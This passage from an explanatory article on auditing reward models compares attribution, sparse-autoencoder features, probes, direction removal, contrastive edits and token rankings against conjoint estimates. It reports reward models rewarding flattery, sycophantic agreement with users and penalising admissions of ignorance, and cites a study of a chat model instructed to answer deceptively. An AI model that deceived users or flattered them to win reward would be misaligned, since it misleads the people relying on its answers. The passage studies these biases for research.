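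The weights in such a model are exact, unlike those in a regression on someone else's choices. If correctness has a weight of 3.0, raising the correctness rating by 0.1 always adds 0.3 points. But the ratings still come from a neural network. Suppose a developer gives flattery a weight of −0.5, and a compliment also leads the network to raise its correctness rating by 0.2. The compliment then lowers the score by 0.5 points directly but raises it by 0.6 through correctness, a net gain of 0.1 points despite the negative weight. The developer will discover this only by scoring the same answer with and without the compliment.

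## Audits that look inside the model or at parts of the text

A researcher who has a reward model's weights can examine its activations, the lists of numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Researchers can search the activations for attributes, or change them and see how the score responds. They can also test which parts of a text matter to the score without looking inside the network. Methods that assign a score to parts of the input or to features inside the model are called attribution methods. Some need far fewer specially written texts than a conjoint design, but not all measure effects.

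### Contributions and effects

In most reward models, the score is r = w · h + b, where h is the final list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Each layer adds its output to a running total that becomes h, so the score divides exactly into one contribution per part of the network, each measured in points of reward. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for examining reward models, calculates these contributions.

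The layers' contributions to the score look like part-worths, but they don't measure the layers' effects on the score. Suppose an early layer detects a compliment and adds 0.3 points. A later layer uses the early layer's output and subtracts 0.5 points whenever that output signals a compliment. The early layer's contribution is +0.3, but removing the layer would also remove the later subtraction, so its effect is −0.2.

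To measure effects, Nadaf swapped the activations of one part of the network between the preferred and rejected responses, then let the rest of the network run. Over about 695 response pairs, the average rank correlation between contributions and effects was −0.26 for an earlier Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, so a part's contribution was a poor guide to its effect. The ArmoRM result is harder to interpret because the library by default averages that model's 19 scores, which the model weights separately.

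### Features from a sparse autoencoder

One layer may respond to many attributes, so splitting the score among layers does not show which attributes the model rewards. Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find common differences between responses in preference data. Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder on a reward model's activations, then name each pattern it finds, called a feature, by reading the texts in which that feature is most active.

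An early experiment in 2024 did this for a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. One feature was active on the word "know" after "I don't". Deleting it raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02 and didn't change the score of the competing response, where the feature was inactive. The reward model was apparently deducting about 1.2 points for an admission of ignorance. Other features responded to web addresses and to thanks, and adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer about the capital of France raised its score. But deleting the matching features often removed only part of such a difference in score, so the autoencoders hadn't captured everything that caused it.

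Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided this gap by making the features part of the reward model, which they call SARM. They built it in three steps:

1. They trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model as it processed ordinary text.
2. They discarded the second half of the network and attached one weight to each feature.
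3. They kept the autoencoder fixed and trained the weights and the remaining layers on 80,000 comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

The score is the sum of each feature's activation multiplied by its weight. In the version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, there are 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. GPT-4o named them after reading texts that activated them. Four examples are:

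| GPT-4o's name for the feature | Weight (ten-thousandths) | A text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.0 | The end of a calculation, with the answer in a box |
| Ethical considerations | +7.1 | An invitation to ask more questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.3 | A joke about three nationalities in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 | Advice to delete evidence of hacking |

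A feature's weight alone doesn't show how much it affects the reward model's choice. A feature with a small weight can still matter if its activation is large. The calculation feature is probably active in both responses to a mathematics question, so much of its contribution would cancel when the reward model compares them. The features' names are also uncertain. An invitation to ask more questions is polite but has little to do with ethics, so the second feature may partly reward polite endings.

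A matched pair would make the weights more useful, because the researcher could use them to see how the model computed the difference in score. If a compliment raises SARM's score by 0.4, the researcher can divide the increase exactly among the features whose activations changed. For example, a friendliness feature might add 0.5 and a politeness feature 0.1, while a feature for empty phrases subtracts 0.2.

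A reward that is a sum of features may not be a sum of attributes. Half of the original network comes before the features, so a feature could be active only in answers that are both hedged and correct. Its weight would then be part of an interaction effect, but nobody would know this without looking at answers with every combination of the two attributes.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could adjust the model's preferences. They found the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and barely changed elsewhere. Changing a weight changes the score of every response in which the feature is active, so the test mainly shows that this feature was active in those preferred responses and largely inactive elsewhere.

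The design did not reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model almost twice its size. Replacing the trained autoencoder with one that had random starting values lowered the score to 68.4.

### Probes and unused information

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts an attribute of a text from a model's activations. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used probes to build MRMBench, a benchmark covering six attributes. They ran responses with existing ratings through each reward model, recorded the final activations and trained a linear classifier to predict the ratings. The table shows accuracy on the benchmark's two-label version for a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and for the Llama chat model itself.

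| Attribute | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B (reward model) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Helpfulness | 71.1% | 66.3% |
| Correctness | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| Coherence | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| Complexity | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 79.1% |

Only harmlessness differs by more than 5 points. Most of what the probes detected in the reward model may therefore have been there before preference training. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Huo and colleagues also say their baselines had some training on preference data.

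Some of the probe accuracies may not reflect the activations at all. The probes for five reward models all score exactly 90.9 per cent on complexity. The most likely explanation is that about 91 per cent of the test responses have the same label and these probes predict that label every time.

Even an accurate probe can't show that the reward model uses an attribute. Suppose h contains just two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, and their weights in w are 3 and 0. A probe could recover length perfectly, but length wouldn't affect the score. This is plausible in a real reward model, because it starts as a general language model and training doesn't have to erase information that the score doesn't use.

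In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between what a probe can decode from a model and what affects the model's answers. They used a chat model, Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked autoencoder features by how closely they aligned with an existing probe for truth, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers. Deleting 16 that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe changed 6 per cent, and deleting random features changed 1 per cent. On held-out statements, the first two figures were closer, at 12 and 8.5 per cent.

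Huo and colleagues try to identify which attributes a reward model relies on for a particular response. They group responses by label, find the centre of each group's activations, and measure how far the new response's activations are from each centre. They interpret a short distance as reliance on that attribute. But a short distance shows only that the response resembles others with that label. In the two-number example, a long answer would be close to other long answers even though the score ignores length.

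The distances can still help in training. When Huo and colleagues ignored the scores of responses that were far from every centre, the resulting assistant beat the starting model in 62.5 per cent of comparisons. The figure was 57.3 per cent with ordinary training and 54.3 per cent when they ignored the same number of responses at random. A large distance may mean that a response is unfamiliar and its score unreliable, whatever attributes the reward model relies on.

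### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues tested whether a reward model uses an attribute by removing it from the activations. To find the direction for hedging, they collected the final activations for answers with a hedge (h⁺) and for the same answers without one (h⁻). They then calculated

p = (mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻) / length of that difference

h_new = h − α (p · h) p

The first formula gives the direction in which hedging moves the activations on average. In the second, p · h measures how far a response's activations extend in that direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it.

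When the score is w · h + b, the removal changes it by −α (p · h)(w · p). If w · p is zero, the score stays the same because it doesn't depend on that direction. If α is 1, the hedged and unhedged answers that defined p must have the same average score afterwards, so only new answers can test the method.

The removal does not have to eliminate interactions. In the invented reward model, a hedge costs 1.4 points in a correct answer and 0.2 in a wrong one, an average of 0.8. Suppose that removing the direction gives every hedged answer 0.8 points back:

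| | Correct, unhedged | Correct, hedged | Wrong, hedged | Wrong, unhedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.0 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| After | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Hedging now has no average effect, but its interaction with correctness is still −1.2. The scores also follow the order Fein and colleagues proposed for a capable reward model, with hedges lowering the scores of correct answers and raising those of wrong ones.

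The results were similar in the five real reward models. The first column of results below shows how lengthening a correct answer changed its win rate against a wrong one. The other two show how often the model preferred the hedged version of a correct answer, averaged over four sets of questions. Each cell gives the figure before and after removing the relevant direction.

| Reward model | Effect of length (points) | Prefers the hedge, if it ranked the correct answer first | Prefers the hedge, if it did not |
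|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 30% → 41% | 46% → 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 1% → 37% | 9% → 61% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 3% → 32% | 9% → 52% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 5% → 28% | 26% → 67% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 2% → 35% | 6% → 61% |

For Skywork-Llama-8B, the difference between the last two columns grew from 4 to 26 points. The general penalty for hedging had hidden an interaction that was already in the activations.

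The same method reduced the effect of an answer's position in a list for three of the five models in each test format. Fein and colleagues also removed the directions for low, medium and high confidence to improve the models' use of confidence labels. At α = 1, the correlation between the label a model favoured and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had used the labels more sensibly beforehand.

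Sycophancy was much harder to remove. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, the removal mostly reduced agreement with users who were right. On questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong, this agreement fell from 82 to 28 per cent. On questions that it would otherwise have got right, its agreement with users who were wrong fell only from 52 to 50 per cent. Both figures would have fallen to zero if the removal had made the model ignore the user's opinion. Results for the other models were mixed.

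Fein and colleagues think the activations mix agreement with useful information. They trained classifiers to distinguish agreement with a user who is right from agreement with a user who is wrong. These classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that separated long from short answers scored between 0.84 and 1.00, but they had to detect whether an answer was long, not separate two kinds of long answer. A fairer comparison would test how well a classifier can tell agreement from disagreement.

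The researchers also put a preference for the style of particular language models in the resistant group. They measured whether a reward model gave higher scores to text to which one language model assigned a higher probability than other language models did. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, ignoring sign, but individual values reached 0.37. The evidence that this preference resists removal is weaker than for sycophancy, because deleting one direction reduced the style classifier's accuracy to near chance in four of the five models, much as it did for hedging.

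### Edited responses and single words

Other methods need only the reward model's scores. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses and had GPT-4o edit one response at a time, making the preferred one worse or the rejected one better. Each edit targeted one of 15 attributes, such as clarity or harmlessness. They called an edit a counterfactual if it reversed the reward model's preference and a semifactual if it did not.

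One pair of responses answered a request for information about a phone number. Two reward models with the same architecture but different training data both preferred the response that protected the owner's privacy. The first model reversed its preference when GPT-4o made that response less appropriate, sensitive, relevant, assertive or informative. The second reversed only when the response became less sensitive or less informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's preference had a better basis, although informativeness isn't obviously about privacy. In another pair, a refusal to discuss betting on dog fights scored higher when it was rewritten to be disrespectful to the user.

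To summarise many pairs, they report how often edits to each attribute reverse the preference. Like other measures based on choices, this rate depends on how close the original scores were. For example, a compliment that adds 0.4 points reverses a gap of 0.3 but not one of 0.5. Each edit is a single rewrite, so the rate also includes the effect of GPT-4o's accidental changes.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. This required no rewriting. Each model based on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers, and each model based on Gemma scored about 256,000.

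The rankings differed even between two models from the same developer. One ranked "love" near the top, and the other ranked "freedom" first. The second model's lowest-scoring items were mostly fragments of code, but they also included "homosexuals", which scored −11.3, below "jihadists" at −11.1. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected examples that reward models learn from. A researcher with a fixed list of attributes such as length and hedging would not have found the low score for "homosexuals".

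The models scored positive words higher when the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, but negative words higher when it asked for the *worst*. That is sensible, but the models also tended to score common words higher on both prompts. After controlling for how positive or negative a word was, the researchers found a significant preference for common words in five of the ten models on the "greatest" prompt and in eight on the "worst" prompt.

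Scoring the entire vocabulary leaves no sampling error for that prompt, but it doesn't separate the effects of a word's attributes. Common words differ from rare ones in meaning as well as frequency, so the regression has the same problem as a choice model fitted to existing comparisons. One-word answers are also unlike most of what an assistant writes, and a word that scores badly alone may have little effect in a paragraph.

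### Comparison with conjoint estimates

The methods differ in what they change, what access they need and what they can discover:

| Method | What the researcher changes | Needs the weights? | Can find unlisted attributes? | Interactions between attributes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjoint design | Attributes of the text | No | No | Estimates them | Points of reward |
| Autoencoder features | Nothing, unless the researcher edits a feature | Yes | Yes | May be inside a feature | Points of reward |
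| Probe | Nothing | Yes | No | Does not measure them | Accuracy |
| Removing a direction | The activations | Yes | No | Visible only with crossed attributes | Change in scores or choices |
| Contrastive edits | One attribute of the text | No | No | Does not measure them | Share of preferences reversed |
| Token rankings | The whole response | No | Yes | Between the word and the prompt | Points of reward |

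A researcher can use autoencoders and token rankings to find new attributes for a conjoint design. One candidate, based on SARM's "ethical considerations" feature, is an invitation to ask more questions. The researcher could end half the answers with the invitation and the other half with a neutral sentence of equal length, and vary correctness and flattery independently. If the invitation raises the score, it belongs on the list of attributes. If it doesn't, the feature may matter only in other texts, or other features may cancel its effect.

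A researcher can also use AMCEs to check whether a feature or direction in a reward model carries the effect of hedging. If it does, removing it should shrink the AMCE of hedging. The researcher should find the direction with one set of prompts and estimate the AMCEs with another, because removing the direction makes the average effect on the first set zero by construction.

The other AMCEs are needed as a control, because a smaller hedging effect could reflect a general compression of the scores. When Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B, the average gap between good and bad responses on RewardBench 2 fell from 10.7 to 7.6 points, although accuracy hardly changed. Suppose the AMCEs start at −0.8 for hedging and 2.4 for correctness. If they become −0.6 and 1.8, both have shrunk by a quarter and the removal was not specific to hedging. Values of −0.1 and 2.3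 would indicate a specific removal, since the correctness effect would have barely changed. Removing random directions, as Tiwari and colleagues did with random features, would show how much change to expect from any removal.

If the AMCE of hedging doesn't shrink, the reward model may not use that direction, or it may encode the same information in several other directions. The conjoint estimate is valid in either case, because it measures how the score responds to the text and requires no assumptions about how the network computes that score.

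No published study appears to have run both a full conjoint design and an internal audit on the same reward model. Fein and colleagues come closest. They cross correctness with hedging and test the combinations before and after a removal, but they study the other attributes separately. Nadaf's library includes paired tests for length, confidence, formatting, sycophancy and repetition, and tools for adding a direction to the activations and measuring the change in reward. Its paired tests also treat each attribute separately, so a researcher would have to supply responses that cross the attributes.
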